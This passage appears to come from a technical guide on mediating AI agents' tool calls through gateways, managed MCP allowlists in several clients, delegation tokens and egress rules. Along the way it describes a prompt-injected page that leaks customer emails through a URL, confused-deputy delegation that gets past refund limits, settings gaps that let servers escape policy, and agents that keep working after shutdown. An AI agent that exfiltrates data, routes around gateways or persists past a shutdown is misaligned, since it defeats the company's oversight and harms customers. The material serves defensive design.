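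Approval requests can also let the company decide whether a call goes ahead. By default, OpenAI's Responses API asks the application for approval before sharing data with a remote server. Each request includes the tool's name and arguments, and each approval applies to one call. A person or a program could answer. The retailer's application could check each request against the gateway's rules and return the decision, which would be real mediation even though the call never crosses the retailer's network. This works only if the developer leaves approvals on, and OpenAI lets developers skip them for selected tools or a whole server to save time.

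A hosted search has no server address to replace, so a company mostly chooses whether to offer it at all. The model can't use a hosted tool that the request doesn't include. To enforce this centrally, a company could send its model traffic through a proxy that rejects any request listing a hosted tool. According to Anthropic's documentation from September 2025, an organization's administrator also had to enable web search before developers could use it through Anthropic's interface. If the retailer's agent still needs to search, the retailer can offer a search tool through an MCP server behind its gateway. This would bring the 90 searches under its rules, but the retailer would have to run another service.

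Filters are a middle course. They stop some calls, but they run at the provider and have their own pitfalls:

- Anthropic lets a developer list allowed or blocked websites for a search, but not both in one request. For its tool that retrieves web pages, an entry containing a path never matches. Blocking `example.com/private` therefore blocks nothing, while blocking `example.com` works.
- For remote MCP servers, Anthropic lets developers enable or disable tools by name. If a name doesn't exist on the server, the request still succeeds and only Anthropic's own log contains a warning. A misspelled entry on a list of disabled tools therefore leaves the dangerous tool available. With a list of enabled tools, the same mistake makes a tool unavailable, which somebody will notice.
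- A beta feature at Anthropic lets developers fix a server's list of tools in the request, so that tools added later don't reach the model. Like a gateway's fingerprints, it misses new code behind an unchanged description.

Tool calls that seem harmless individually can be dangerous together. OpenAI describes a web page that tells a model to look up a customer and put the customer's email address in a URL. When the model opens the URL, the page's owner receives the email address, even though the model had read-only access to the customer database. OpenAI advises searching the web and querying the database in separate requests, so that the request with access to customer records has no way to send them out. If both tools run in the provider's cloud, this separation is more useful than a gateway, because the gateway receives neither call.

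### Limits when a cloud vendor supplies the model

Companies often get models through a cloud vendor, and the hosted features vary by vendor. In July 2026, Anthropic offered its MCP connector through its own API, Claude Platform on AWS and Microsoft Foundry, but not through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. On Foundry, it worked only with deployments that Anthropic hosts. A developer using Claude on Bedrock would have had to run an MCP client, which is more work but lets the company route the connection through its gateway.

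Similarly, in sessions where Claude Code fetches connectors itself, it doesn't load them when the model comes from Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform. But a self-hosted Claude Code session that sends its model requests to Bedrock still sends the conversation, including tool results, to Anthropic.

AWS, Microsoft and Google also offer their own gateways for agents. A company that gets its model and gateway from the same vendor should still check whether the vendor's hosted tools go through that gateway.

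A cloud vendor's access rules can block some calls at their destination. Google's VPC Service Controls restrict which networks can reach a project's data. If a project uses them, a rule allowing Anthropic's addresses doesn't let through Claude Tag's queries to BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The queries fail, which at least alerts the company to the problem.

### Records that arrive after the call

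The provider's logs can't stop a call, but for a hosted search they may be the only evidence besides the response itself. OpenAI keeps the data sent to MCP servers for 30 days when the developer has response storage on. Organizations with Zero Data Retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI doesn't keep customers' content, have no such log, so they have to save the records from each response themselves.

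Anthropic collects the parameters and responses of connector calls, but they don't automatically appear in the customer's log. The retailer would have to find out which records it can export, how soon they arrive and whether they include the parameters. If a record shows only that someone used the document connector, the retailer can't tell whether the call was a search or a deletion.

Tunnels spread the record of a tool call across more places. ChatGPT's compliance logs don't report individual tunnel requests as events, but they do record when someone uses an app that the tunnel connects to. A separate audit log records when an administrator creates, changes or deletes a tunnel. `tunnel-client` doesn't log the raw requests by default. If the retailer wants to know which ticket Claude changed, the best place to look is probably the ticket server, or the gateway if the tunnel ends there.

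## Work handed from one agent to another

The retailer's customer-service agent hands 30 tasks a day to a billing agent. Delegation here means giving a task to another agent that has its own tools and permissions. The fifth premise was that the agent the gateway evaluates is the one the work is done for. Delegation can make this premise false even when every tool call goes through the gateway.

Suppose the retailer has now moved its refund function behind the gateway as an MCP tool called `refund`. The billing agent is allowed to call it, but the customer-service agent is not, because any customer can write to the customer-service agent and might persuade it to pay them.

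### Four forms of delegation

| Form | How the task travels | What the first agent's gateway receives |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent in the same program | As a function call in the program | Nothing |
| Handoff within a framework | The framework makes the second agent the active one | Nothing |
| Remote agent over the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol | As a web request to the second agent's address | Nothing, or one message in plain language if the gateway also carries A2A |
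| Agent presented as an MCP tool | As an ordinary MCP tool call | One call to a tool such as `ask_billing` |

In the first two forms, both agents run in one program, so the task moves between them without a message a gateway could read. A sub-agent reports back to the first agent, while in a handoff the second agent takes over the conversation. The billing agent's own MCP calls still reach the gateway if its client is configured to use it. But if the two agents share a credential, the gateway can't tell them apart, so the retailer can't allow refunds for one and forbid them for the other.

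A2A is an open standard for messages between agents. Google published it in April 2025, and more than 150 organizations now support it, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). Each agent publishes a file called an agent card, which lists its skills and its address. Another agent sends a message to that address and usually gets back a task with an ID, which it can use to follow the task's progress. The sender learns nothing about the other agent's tools, memory or plans. Developers can easily add this kind of delegation to existing agents, since Microsoft's hosting packages can make any agent built with its framework available over A2A (Microsoft, 2026).

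In the fourth form, an agent sits behind an MCP server with a single tool. The gateway treats it like any other tool, and the main part of the call might look like this:

```json
{"name": "ask_billing",
 "arguments": {"request": "Order 123 never arrived. Please refund the customer 500 dollars."}}
```

The gateway can check the tool's name, but the order number and the amount are inside a sentence, so it has no separate number to compare against a rule such as "no refund above 200 dollars".

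### A refund that passes two checks

With the fourth form, which gives the gateway the most information, a refund could go like this:

1. A customer writes that order 123 never arrived and asks for 500 dollars back.
2. The customer-service agent has no refund tool, so it calls `ask_billing`.
3. The gateway checks whether the customer-service agent may call `ask_billing`, and it may.
4. The billing agent reads the request and calls `refund`.
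5. The gateway checks whether the billing agent may call `refund`, and it may.

The gateway applied its rules correctly both times, but an agent that isn't allowed to issue refunds still caused one. The log records both calls but doesn't link them. With the other three forms, the log would probably contain only the refund, which would seem to have started with the billing agent.

### The confused deputy problem

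Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) describes it as an intermediary acting with authority that the original requester may not have for that operation. Here the billing agent is the deputy, because it uses its legitimate right to issue refunds on behalf of someone who lacks that right.

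*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the failure depends on the receiving agent treating the request as already approved. The paper also describes a variant in which an agent without a permission configures and launches a second agent that has it. If the customer-service agent could start new agents and choose their tools, removing `refund` from its own list would do little to stop it from issuing refunds.

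The MCP project's security guidance uses the same term more narrowly. There, the deputy is an MCP server that connects to an outside service under one fixed identity for all its clients. An attacker can use a user's earlier consent to that identity to get access without the user being asked again. The guidance requires such servers to get consent for each client separately. That fixes the sign-in flaw but doesn't address the retailer's refund, where every agent signed in properly.

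### If the second agent has its own gateway

A defender of gateways could object that the refund didn't bypass anything, because the billing agent's call went through a gateway that had a rule for it and logged it. Shop assistants often ask the accounts department for refunds without having access to the bank account, and people don't consider that a security hole.

This is a fair objection when the second agent checks the request, as an accounts department would. If the billing agent looks up the order, confirms with the courier that the parcel is lost and refuses all other requests, the retailer may be happy to let any agent send it requests. But then the billing agent is enforcing the company's policy, and it is a language model that decides based on the text it receives. Anderson required a reference monitor to be small enough to verify, and a language model is far too large for that.

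The gateway can't make up for this, because it checks the refund against the billing agent's permissions, which are the same whether the request came from a supervisor or from a customer who manipulated the customer-service agent. To apply different rules to these cases, the gateway needs the original requester's identity along with the call.

Checking only the requester doesn't work either. TrueFoundry gives the example of Jane, whose company wants her support assistant to only read tickets and her engineering agent to read and write them. If the server checks only that a request is for Jane, both agents get all of her rights.

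### Tokens that name two parties

The usual way to send an identity with a call is a token, a piece of data that a trusted server issues and normally signs. MCP forbids servers from accepting tokens that weren't issued for them, so the billing agent can't simply forward the token it received from the customer-service agent. One reason for the rule is that the logs of the service behind the server may otherwise attribute a request to the wrong source.

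The standard alternative is token exchange, an extension of OAuth, the common system for giving one program limited access to another. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) distinguishes delegation, where the new token names both the requester and the agent, from impersonation, where it names only the requester and the service can't tell the two apart.

For the retailer, the billing agent would send two tokens to the company's authorization server, one that represents the customer-service agent and one that represents itself. The server could then issue a token with this content:

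```json
{
  "sub": "customer-service-agent",
  "act": {"sub": "billing-agent"},
  "scope": "refund"
}
```

`sub` is the party the work is done for, and `act` is the party doing it. The billing agent attaches this token to its call, and the gateway can refuse the refund because the customer-service agent isn't allowed to issue refunds. The standard doesn't require the server to include both names in the token, so whether it does depends on how the company configures the server.

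The standard also has a rule for longer chains. Suppose a supervisor asks the customer-service agent to settle a complaint, and that agent asks the billing agent for a refund. The token then names the supervisor as `sub` and the billing agent as `act`, with the customer-service agent in a second `act` nested inside the first. According to Jones, earlier actors are "informational only and are not to be considered in access control decisions." A gateway that follows the standard can log the customer-service agent's involvement but can't refuse the refund because of it.

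### Snap's gateway

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, runs a gateway that checks two identities. Snap's *MCP Gateway* reports that the company found the problem through failed tests. When engineers connected one of their first MCP servers to a central gateway, a call that had worked locally was rejected as forbidden. The receiving service had logged the server's own account as the caller instead of the engineer. In another test, an agent proposed a code change for an engineer, and the change appeared under the name of the agent's GitHub app.

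Both failures had the same cause. Snap's internal services identify only the service that calls them directly. If A calls B and B calls C, C can identify B but not A. An agent adds another step to the chain, so everyone who used an agent appeared under that agent's identity.

Snap's solution is the Agent Attestation Token, which identifies both the agent calling the tool and the employee or other agent that first requested the work. Snap lets only a few trusted services obtain tokens for someone else's request, and these services must first verify who made it. One of them is Casper, an agent that Snap employees use to sort tickets and analyze data. When a request starts in Slack, Snap verifies Slack's signature on the message and looks up the sender before issuing the token.

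A call then goes through these steps:

1. The agent calls a tool through the gateway and attaches its token.
2. The gateway reads both names and asks Snap's authorization service about them. For restricted tools, it requires that both the person and the agent have access.
3. The gateway forwards the call with the token to the MCP server.
4. If the tool belongs to Snap, the server passes the token on to the internal service. If it belongs to another company, a separate credential service adds the user's own credentials, so the outside company receives the request as the user's.

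The second step limits both the user and the agent. If an agent has access to a tool restricted to one team, a person outside that team can't use it through the agent. And an agent can do only what its own grants allow, even if its user can do more.

Newly registered agents start with a set of read-only permissions, and everything else requires a grant for a specific tool. Both the agent's team and the tool's owner have to approve before an agent can get a destructive tool. Agents act under their own names by default, and only Casper and a few others may act for a person.

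Snap's security team owns the credential service, which existed before the gateway. Snap considered keeping outside credentials in the gateway, but that would have required building a second system to renew them. The gateway logs tool calls, authorizations and denials.

The gateway provides over 1,100 tools from more than 60 MCP servers. Employees and Casper sent it roughly 1.6 million tool calls in one week of October 2026. Automated jobs running under service accounts made several million more, and Snap's chart shows them reaching roughly 10 million a week. At that level, people and Casper account for about one call in seven. For most of the rest, there is presumably no person whose permissions the gateway can check, so it has to rely on the job's own.

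Cloudflare does something similar for its internal servers. Its *WriteGuard* sums up the approach as "Keep the person, add the agent" and assigns each tool a risk level, so that adding a comment counts as less serious than merging code or deleting records in bulk.

### The overlap of two sets of permissions

Snap's rule for restricted tools is the intersection of two sets. A call is allowed only if the tool is in both the requester's permissions and the agent's. Suppose the retailer has these permissions:

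| Party | `read_order` | `update_ticket` | `refund` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Customer-service agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Billing agent | Yes | No | Yes |

When the customer-service agent asks the billing agent for help, the calculation is:

{`read_order`, `update_ticket`} ∩ {`read_order`, `refund`} = {`read_order`}

The billing agent can look up the order but can't issue the refund. If the supervisor asks the billing agent directly, the overlap is `read_order` and `refund`, so the refund goes through.

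The rule prevents the confused deputy problem, but it also removes much of the reason to delegate. The customer-service agent asks the billing agent for help because it can't issue refunds itself. If the retailer wants it to request small refunds, somebody has to add that permission explicitly, for example for up to 50 dollars and only through the billing agent. This is more work, but it means somebody has decided which refunds the agent may request, which nobody had done before.

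Chains of three parties are harder to authorize. If the supervisor asks the customer-service agent for a refund, and that agent asks the billing agent to issue it, a token naming only the supervisor and the billing agent permits the refund because both have the right to issue one. If the rule requires all three to have that right, the refund fails because the customer-service agent lacks it. The stricter rule blocks a refund the supervisor wanted, but the looser rule also permits one that a customer's message manipulated the customer-service agent into requesting while it was working for the supervisor. Both requests involve the same three parties, so no rule based on identities alone can distinguish them.

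### Research and draft standards on longer chains

Several groups proposed ways to handle longer chains in 2026. One draft hosted by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards, names MCP and A2A systems as places where one program after another exchanges a token. It notes that the existing standard has no common way to preserve and validate the whole path (IETF, 2026). *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six profiles for this, including ones that disclose the full chain, part of it or only the current actor. The April draft also sets out when nested actors become authoritative, which would let a gateway take the customer-service agent into account. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to describe the parties. All of these are drafts,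 so a company that needs longer chains now has to choose its own format.

A complete record of the chain doesn't limit what each agent may do. *Bounded Agents* (2026) argues that authority should shrink at every step and that token exchange has no mechanism for calculating or enforcing the reduction. A token that allows an agent to read documents and send email also can't prevent it from emailing those documents to an outsider.

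*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes Macaroons and Biscuit, older token formats in which any holder can add restrictions but nobody can remove them. If a supervisor's token allows refunds, the customer-service agent could restrict it to a $50 refund on order 123 before passing it to the billing agent. This limits the damage if the billing agent misreads the request, but a customer-service agent that someone has manipulated can leave the restriction out.

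*SentinelAgent* (2026) defines a chain more formally. Each token names a sender, a receiver and the permitted actions, and contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous token. The receiver of each token must be the sender of the next, and the first sender must be a human user. The retailer would have trouble meeting that last condition because its chains usually start with a customer, who has no permissions in its systems. It would have to decide which employee an unattended agent works for.

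Withdrawing permission is another weak point. Under the token exchange standard, exchanging one token for another is a one-time event, and cancelling the first doesn't generally cancel the second. If the retailer shuts down the customer-service agent in the middle of an incident, the billing agent may continue with the refunds it has already accepted. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls agents that keep running "orphaned instances" and argues that a change of permissions has to interrupt work in progress. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA that cancels individual links between agents. With it, the retailer could cut the link from the customer-service agent to the billing agent while the finance staff kept theirs.

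### Gateways that carry agent-to-agent traffic

Some gateways now handle A2A as well as MCP. Kong (2026) added A2A support in April, and Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* describes a gateway for traffic from clients to agents and from agents to anywhere else. If the retailer sent its 30 delegated tasks through one of these gateways, it would at least have a record of each request.

An agent card contains the second agent's own address, so an agent that follows the card connects directly, bypassing the gateway. Kong's *Observability and control layer for Agent-to-Agent protocol traffic* describes a plugin that replaces the addresses in agent cards, presumably so that later requests go through the gateway. But A2A lets agents sign their cards, and changing the address would invalidate the signature, so clients that check signatures would reject the card unless the gateway signed it again.

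Once a request arrives, the gateway can check who sent it and which agent it is for. It can also search the text for sensitive data, as policies from MuleSoft do. But the gateway can't check which operation the sender is requesting. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity tools for agents, explains that an A2A request has no field for the skill or operation, so the receiving agent infers it from the text.

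The open-source proxy agentgateway can check an MCP caller's role against rules for individual tools, as DZone's *Part 2* demonstrates. For A2A, however, a sample log line in its documentation records the method as `message/stream`, which means only that one agent sent another a message and asked for updates.

The retailer could block messages that contain the word "refund", but the billing agent might still issue one if the customer-service agent wrote "please make this right for the customer". A second language model that classified each message by its meaning would catch more, but it would have to guess what the billing agent will do before that agent has chosen an action.

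AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the sender declares the operation, such as a refund for order 123, in a separate field. The gateway or the receiving agent could then apply an ordinary rule to it. Because the sender could declare anything, AGNTCY would allow a declaration only to narrow the sender's existing permissions, and would still require the receiving agent to check the work it actually performs. Nobody has registered such an extension yet.

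For now, the better place to stop a refund is the billing agent's call to `refund`, where the gateway has a tool name and an amount. The gateway still needs the requester's identity there. Google's gateway bases authorization decisions on the agent's identity, so a company that adopts it should check whether the gateway's rules can also use the requester's identity.

A2A does let agents bring in a person. If the billing agent reaches a step that needs approval, it can pause the task and ask for authorization. The customer-service agent can then pause its own task and pass the request up until it reaches the supervisor. The supervisor then knows both the original complaint and the exact refund, which is more information than was available to either gateway check. Ghumare explains that the pause itself doesn't grant anything, and that an approval doesn't automatically cover later messages in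 the same task. A2A leaves developers to define what the approval covers, how long it lasts and how to withdraw it.

The retailer also has to match the records afterwards. Ghumare notes that each layer keeps its own logs and recommends labeling them with A2A's task and context IDs. If the billing agent adds the task ID to its refund calls, the retailer can trace a payment back to the request that caused it. This doesn't always work, because an A2A agent may answer a simple request with a single message without creating a task.

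## Managed client settings that limit which servers load

A company can prevent direct connections by making its MCP clients refuse every server except the gateway. Several clients support this through managed settings, which an administrator deploys and the user can't override. A leftover entry like `tickets-test` may stay in the configuration file, but the client no longer connects to it.

These settings control only which servers a client loads, so they don't affect functions inside the agent's own program or searches that the model provider runs. If the retailer's customer-service agent ran on Claude Code, managed settings could stop its 60 direct ticket calls, but they would also affect its 220 calls to the local file server.

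### Ways to restrict servers in Claude Code

The strictest option is a file called `managed-mcp.json`, which an administrator puts in a system directory on each machine. According to Anthropic, Claude Code then loads only the servers in that file, apart from in-process servers and any that the company provides through another managed setting. It ignores servers from users, projects and plugins. The retailer's file could have a single entry:

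```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "gateway": { "type": "http", "url": "ADDRESS OF THE GATEWAY" }
  }
}
```

Anyone who uses the machine can read this file, so it shouldn't contain a shared key. Employees can sign in to the gateway individually instead.

The other options give users more freedom:

| Setting | Servers that users can have | Does it stop `tickets-test`? |
|---|---|---|
| `managed-mcp.json` | Only those in the file | Yes |
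| `managedMcpServers` | Those the company provides, plus their own | No |
| Allowlist that only administrators can extend | Any that match the list | Yes, if the list is narrow enough |
| Allowlist that users can extend | Any that match the list or the user's additions | Only until the user adds it |
| Denylist | Any that don't match the list | Only if an entry matches it |

The second option, `managedMcpServers`, solves one earlier problem, in which a developer's local `tickets` entry replaced the gateway's entry in the project file. A server the company provides this way takes precedence over a user's entry with the same name. But `tickets-test` would still load because it has a different name.

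A denylist is the weakest option against unregistered servers, because the company has to know about a server before it can list it.

### The flag that stops users from widening the allowlist

An allowlist or denylist can identify a server by its address (`serverUrl`), launch command (`serverCommand`) or name (`serverName`). Claude Code combines the list entries from all settings files, including the user's own. It then checks the denylist, and no other setting can override a match there. If an allowlist exists, the server must also match one of its entries.

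The company's own servers generally skip the allowlist check, as do a few built-in ones, such as the server that connects Claude Code to an open code editor.

Because Claude Code combines the lists, a developer who wants `tickets-test` back can get around the policy by adding the ticket server's address to an allowlist in their own settings. To prevent this, the administrator has to set `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` to true, which makes Claude Code ignore allowlists from users and projects. A similarly named flag, `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, doesn't protect the server list.

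Denylists combine even when the flag is on, so a developer can block the gateway for themselves. Doing so removes their access to its tools but doesn't give them another route.

Anthropic explains that if administrators turn on the flag but none of their settings contain an allowlist, Claude Code normally loads every server that passes the denylist. If they deploy two allowlists through different channels, Claude Code by default uses only the one from the higher-ranked channel. Settings from Anthropic's servers rank above settings on the machine, so a broad list in the online admin console would replace a strict one on a laptop.

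### Four servers checked against one policy

This policy admits only the gateway's address:

```json
{
  "allowManagedMcpServersOnly": true,
  "allowedMcpServers": [
    { "serverUrl": "ADDRESS OF THE GATEWAY" }
  ]
}
```

Suppose a developer's configuration has contained each of these entries at some point:

| Entry | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `gateway`, at the gateway's address | Loads | The address matches |
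| `tickets-test`, at the ticket server's own address | Blocked | The address doesn't match |
| `files`, which runs `file-server /srv/returns` | Blocked | The list has no command or name for it to match |
| `gateway`, at the ticket server's own address | Blocked | The address doesn't match, and the name doesn't count |

An allowlist doesn't install anything, so somebody still has to add the gateway to each client. The retailer could do this for everyone with `managedMcpServers`.

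The policy stops the 60 direct ticket calls, but it also stops the 220 file calls, so the agent can no longer read the returns folder. The retailer could approve the file server's command, but those calls would then be unmediated again. If it uses the `call-checker` wrapper described earlier, it can approve the wrapper's command:

```json
{ "serverCommand": ["call-checker", "file-server", "/srv/returns"] }
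```

Claude Code compares every argument in order, so an entry that starts the file server without the wrapper, or with a different folder, doesn't match.

Wildcards in addresses make it easy to approve more servers than intended. If the gateway and the ticket server are both under `retailer.example`, a pattern that allows every host under that domain admits both. If they share a host, a pattern without a path also admits both, because it matches every path on that host.

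Claude Code fills in environment variables before it compares addresses with the allowlist. If a variable changes and an approved entry starts to point to the ticket server, the new address no longer matches the list. The fixed file doesn't have this protection unless the company also deploys an allowlist, so its entries should contain literal addresses.

### Why names don't work

If the retailer had approved the name `gateway` instead of the address, the fourth entry in the table would load, and its calls would go straight to the ticket server. The user chooses the name, and it doesn't affect where the calls go.

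Addresses and commands work better because the client acts on the same value that it checks. If a developer changes an entry's address to match the allowlist, the client connects to the gateway, as the company intended, and if a developer copies an approved command, the client runs that command.

Adding the gateway's name to an allowlist that already contains its address weakens the policy. Once the list contains an address, Claude Code ignores names for remote servers, but it still accepts them for stdio servers unless the list also contains a command. If the listed name is `gateway` and the list has no command, any local program that someone calls `gateway` would load.

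### GitHub Copilot and VS Code

In August 2026, GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* introduced similar lists for Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. Like Claude Code's, the lists are called `allowedMcpServers` and `deniedMcpServers` and can match servers by address, command or name. The Copilot app, Copilot CLI and VS Code enforced them at launch. If a policy is malformed or Copilot can't verify it, Copilot blocks servers.

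Copilot handles multiple lists differently from Claude Code. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*, a server has to pass the allowlist in every source that has one, so a second list can only narrow the first. An enterprise can mark its lists as overridable, which lets individual teams replace them. If the retailer did this, it would have to check each team's list to know whether only the gateway can load.

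Administrators can't block GitHub's own servers, such as the one built into Copilot. In Copilot's cloud sessions, the lists also don't cover servers defined in a repository's custom agent profiles. GitHub suggests using the cloud firewall to block the domains that those servers need to start.

GitHub now recommends the lists over an older, weaker method. GitHub's *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders*, from September 2025, describes that method, which let companies limit developers to servers in a private registry but checked local servers only by ID. GitHub planned to add checks on commands and arguments in October. *MCP private registry enforcement*, GitHub's documentation for the method, still lists name or ID matching as a limitation and warns that users can bypass it by editing configuration files. A company that set up the registry in 2025 may therefore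 have a weaker policy than it thinks.

VS Code can run Claude and Codex agents as well as Copilot, but those two can't enforce Copilot's managed settings. According to Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*, VS Code therefore disables both by default when such settings apply. This default is sensible because a developer could otherwise escape the policy by switching agents in the same editor. Since version 1.147, administrators can allow either agent, but its sessions then run without Copilot's MCP controls.

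### Codex and other clients

OpenAI's Codex reads its restrictions from a file called `requirements.toml`. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes an allowlist in which a server's name and its identity, meaning its address or command, must both match. The retailer's entry would be:

```toml
[mcp_servers.gateway]
identity = { url = "ADDRESS OF THE GATEWAY" }
```

Codex would disable an entry named `gateway` that pointed to the ticket server. It would also disable the real gateway under any other name, which is inconvenient but doesn't open a gap. According to OpenAI's *Restrict MCP servers from requirements.toml (#9101)*, the developer who added the feature considered making Codex refuse to start if any configured server didn't match, but rejected this because one unapproved entry would have stopped Codex from launching.

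Some clients have much weaker allowlists. According to Cline, its coding agent checks local servers against an allowlist only by their configured name. A separate setting stops users from adding their own remote servers.

| Client | What has to match | Effect of an empty allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Address or command; a name counts only if the list has no stricter entries for that type of server | Blocks all except the company's own and built-in servers |
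| GitHub Copilot | Address, command or name | Blocks all except built-in servers |
| Codex | Name, and address or command | Blocks all |
| Cline (local servers) | Name | Blocks none |

An empty list disables servers in Codex, but in Cline it leaves every local server available.

### Four assumptions behind the policy

#### The policy reaches the device

A company usually delivers these settings through device management, software that configures employees' computers remotely, or from the client vendor's servers. Neither method covers everything. A Claude Code session in Anthropic's cloud doesn't read files on the employee's laptop, so it needs settings from Anthropic's servers. Device management doesn't affect personal laptops the company hasn't enrolled.

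Unattended agents are easy to miss. Anthropic warns that an API key from its developer console belongs to a different organization from the company's Claude Team or Enterprise account, so an automated job that uses such a key doesn't receive the settings the company configured for its employees. If the retailer's customer-service agent signs in this way, it could keep its direct connection to the ticket server after all the employees' laptops have lost theirs. The usual fix is to put the settings file on the machine that runs the job.

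#### The user isn't an administrator

Ordinary users can't write to the system directories and registry keys that hold these settings. Many developers, however, have administrator rights because they need to install software, and those rights let them edit the settings. The company can remove the rights. It can instead have its device management software restore the settings on a schedule, though a developer's changes stay in effect until the next run.

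On Windows, Claude Code can also read settings from a part of the registry that each user can change. Anthropic advises treating that location as "a convenience default rather than an enforcement channel".

Settings fetched from Anthropic's servers depend less on the local file, because the next successful fetch overwrites any edit to the saved copy. Anthropic still calls them "a client-side control, not a security boundary" and warns that users of unmanaged devices can bypass them without administrator rights. For stronger enforcement, it recommends deploying settings through device management.

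#### The client honors the policy

Claude Code's settings, like JFrog's wrapper, don't affect other clients, such as Cursor. The company needs a policy for each client it permits and a way to block the rest. Companies usually block them with application control, an operating system feature that lets only approved programs run.

An old version of an approved client can cause the same problem. Versions of Claude Code before 2.1.259 ignore `managedMcpServers`, so their users wouldn't receive the gateway. Updates can also change what a policy does. Before 2.1.259, an allowlist filtered the servers in `managed-mcp.json`. Now most of those servers load whether or not they match the allowlist, so a server that a company had blocked this way could start loading after an update, without notice. Administrators can set a minimum version, but this doesn't end sessions already running.

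An employee who uses the approved client with a personal account doesn't receive the company's server-delivered settings. Sign-in restrictions address this problem. The security vendor PromptArmor's *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins* describes a Claude Code setting, `forceLoginOrgUUID`, that requires an account from a listed organization. It also blocks sessions that use an API key, so the retailer would have to check that it doesn't lock out its own unattended agents. The setting should be on the device, since one delivered from the company's account would arrive only after the employee had signed in to that account. VS Code has a similar policy that keeps AI features off until the user signs in with a GitHub account from an approved organization.

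#### An approved command still runs the approved code

An allowlist checks the text of a command, not the program it starts. If someone replaces the program at an approved location, the command still matches.

The code can also change without anyone touching the machine. JFrog's sample settings don't specify a version of Agent Guard, and GitHub's sample allowlist approves `npx @playwright/mcp@latest`, which covers each new release of that package, including any that nobody at the company has reviewed. In the coding agent Amp, approval is designed to cover a package's name and not a specific version, according to Amp's *MCP Registry Allowlist*.

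The retailer's safest approach is probably to install `call-checker` in a directory that ordinary users can't change and to approve its full path. Application control can also check a program's signature or fingerprint before the program runs. This check works less well for packages that run inside a general-purpose program such as Python, because the operating system may check only Python, not the code it loads.

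### Malformed and unreadable settings

Claude Code refuses to start if a managed settings file isn't valid JSON. If the file parses but contains a bad entry, Claude Code generally skips the entry, reports it and applies the rest, although some flags fall back to their strictest value.

A file with the wrong permissions can be worse than a malformed one. If Claude Code doesn't have permission to read the file and no other managed source supplies a policy, every session starts without the company's restrictions. An administrator who made the file readable only by the root account, perhaps to protect it, would turn off the policy for ordinary users. Claude Code reports the failure on its status screen, but someone has to check that screen to see it.

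### When the client can't fetch its settings

Claude Code fetches server-delivered settings when it starts and every hour after that. If a fetch fails, it keeps using the last copy it saved, so a network outage doesn't remove the retailer's allowlist.

The first launch on a machine is riskier because there is no saved copy of the settings. If the fetch fails, Claude Code normally starts without the server-delivered settings, although it still applies any that are on the machine. Even if the fetch succeeds, the session may open before the settings arrive, which leaves a short period without their restrictions. For some Team and Enterprise accounts, Anthropic can require the settings to arrive before a session starts.

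Administrators can also close this gap with `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh`, which makes Claude Code exit if it can't fetch current settings. The flag has to be on the machine already to protect the first launch. It doesn't help with sessions that never fetch these settings, such as those using models from Amazon Bedrock, so those sessions also need settings on the machine. The drawback is that nobody can start Claude Code when Anthropic's servers are unreachable.

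Claude Code applies a stricter rule to servers that the company provides through `managedMcpServers`. It uses the saved copy of that setting only after a fetch confirms it, and it waits up to 30 seconds for that fetch. If the fetch fails but the saved allowlist still applies, the retailer's agent starts without the gateway and can't connect to the ticket server directly either, so it can't do its job but also makes no unmediated ticket calls.

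Other clients make different choices:

- **GitHub Copilot:** It has a flag with the same name. With the flag on, VS Code blocks Copilot's features until it has fetched the settings, while Copilot CLI and the Copilot app restrict the affected operations.
- **VS Code's older registry policy:** VS Code keeps the last restriction it received. If it has never received one and the fetch fails, this policy doesn't restrict any servers.
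- **Amp:** If a machine can't reach the company's registry, Amp blocks every MCP server that the machine would start.

OpenAI's descriptions of Codex conflict. In June 2026, its documentation said that Codex continues without cloud-delivered requirements if the fetch fails and it has no valid saved copy. But according to a comment in Codex's source code from that spring, Codex refuses to load its configuration without the requirements on Business and Enterprise accounts. A company that relies on this refusal should test it on the version it uses, or put the requirements file on each machine.

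Companies often run unattended agents in containers, isolated environments that they create for one job and then delete. A new container normally has no saved settings, so every job is a first launch. If the retailer runs its customer-service agent this way, it should build the settings file into the container's image, where Claude Code can read it without a network connection.

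## Outgoing network rules and isolation

Managed settings work only if the client obeys them, whereas egress lockdown blocks all outgoing network traffic except to approved destinations, regardless of what the client does. If the retailer's agent can reach the gateway but not the ticket server, the `tickets-test` entry can stay in the configuration file, because even a client that ignores every policy will get an error when it tries to connect.

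Anthropic recommends restricting outgoing network traffic for companies that run Claude Code sessions on their own machines. By default, the agent's shell tool runs there without a permission prompt, so commands the model writes can try to contact any host. Anthropic warns that the product "can't verify or enforce this" restriction, so the company's network team must do both.

### Four ways to restrict connections

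The weakest method is a proxy setting. Many programs read an environment variable such as `HTTPS_PROXY` and send their web traffic to the proxy it names. But a program can ignore the variable and connect directly to the ticket server. A second variable, `NO_PROXY`, lists destinations that programs should contact without going through the proxy.

A firewall that denies by default is stronger because it filters traffic no matter which program sends it. The retailer would allow traffic to the gateway's address and a few others, and the firewall would drop everything else.

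Where network rules are set affects what they block and whether a program can remove them. Anthropic warns that rules for a whole subnet don't catch requests to a cloud machine's metadata endpoint, an internal address where programs can obtain the machine's credentials. Blocking that address requires a rule in the container itself. But a program with enough privileges in the container can delete the rules there. GitHub's *Security Architecture* documents a firewall for coding agents that solves this problem. Before the agent starts, the firewall gives up the privilege to change network rules.

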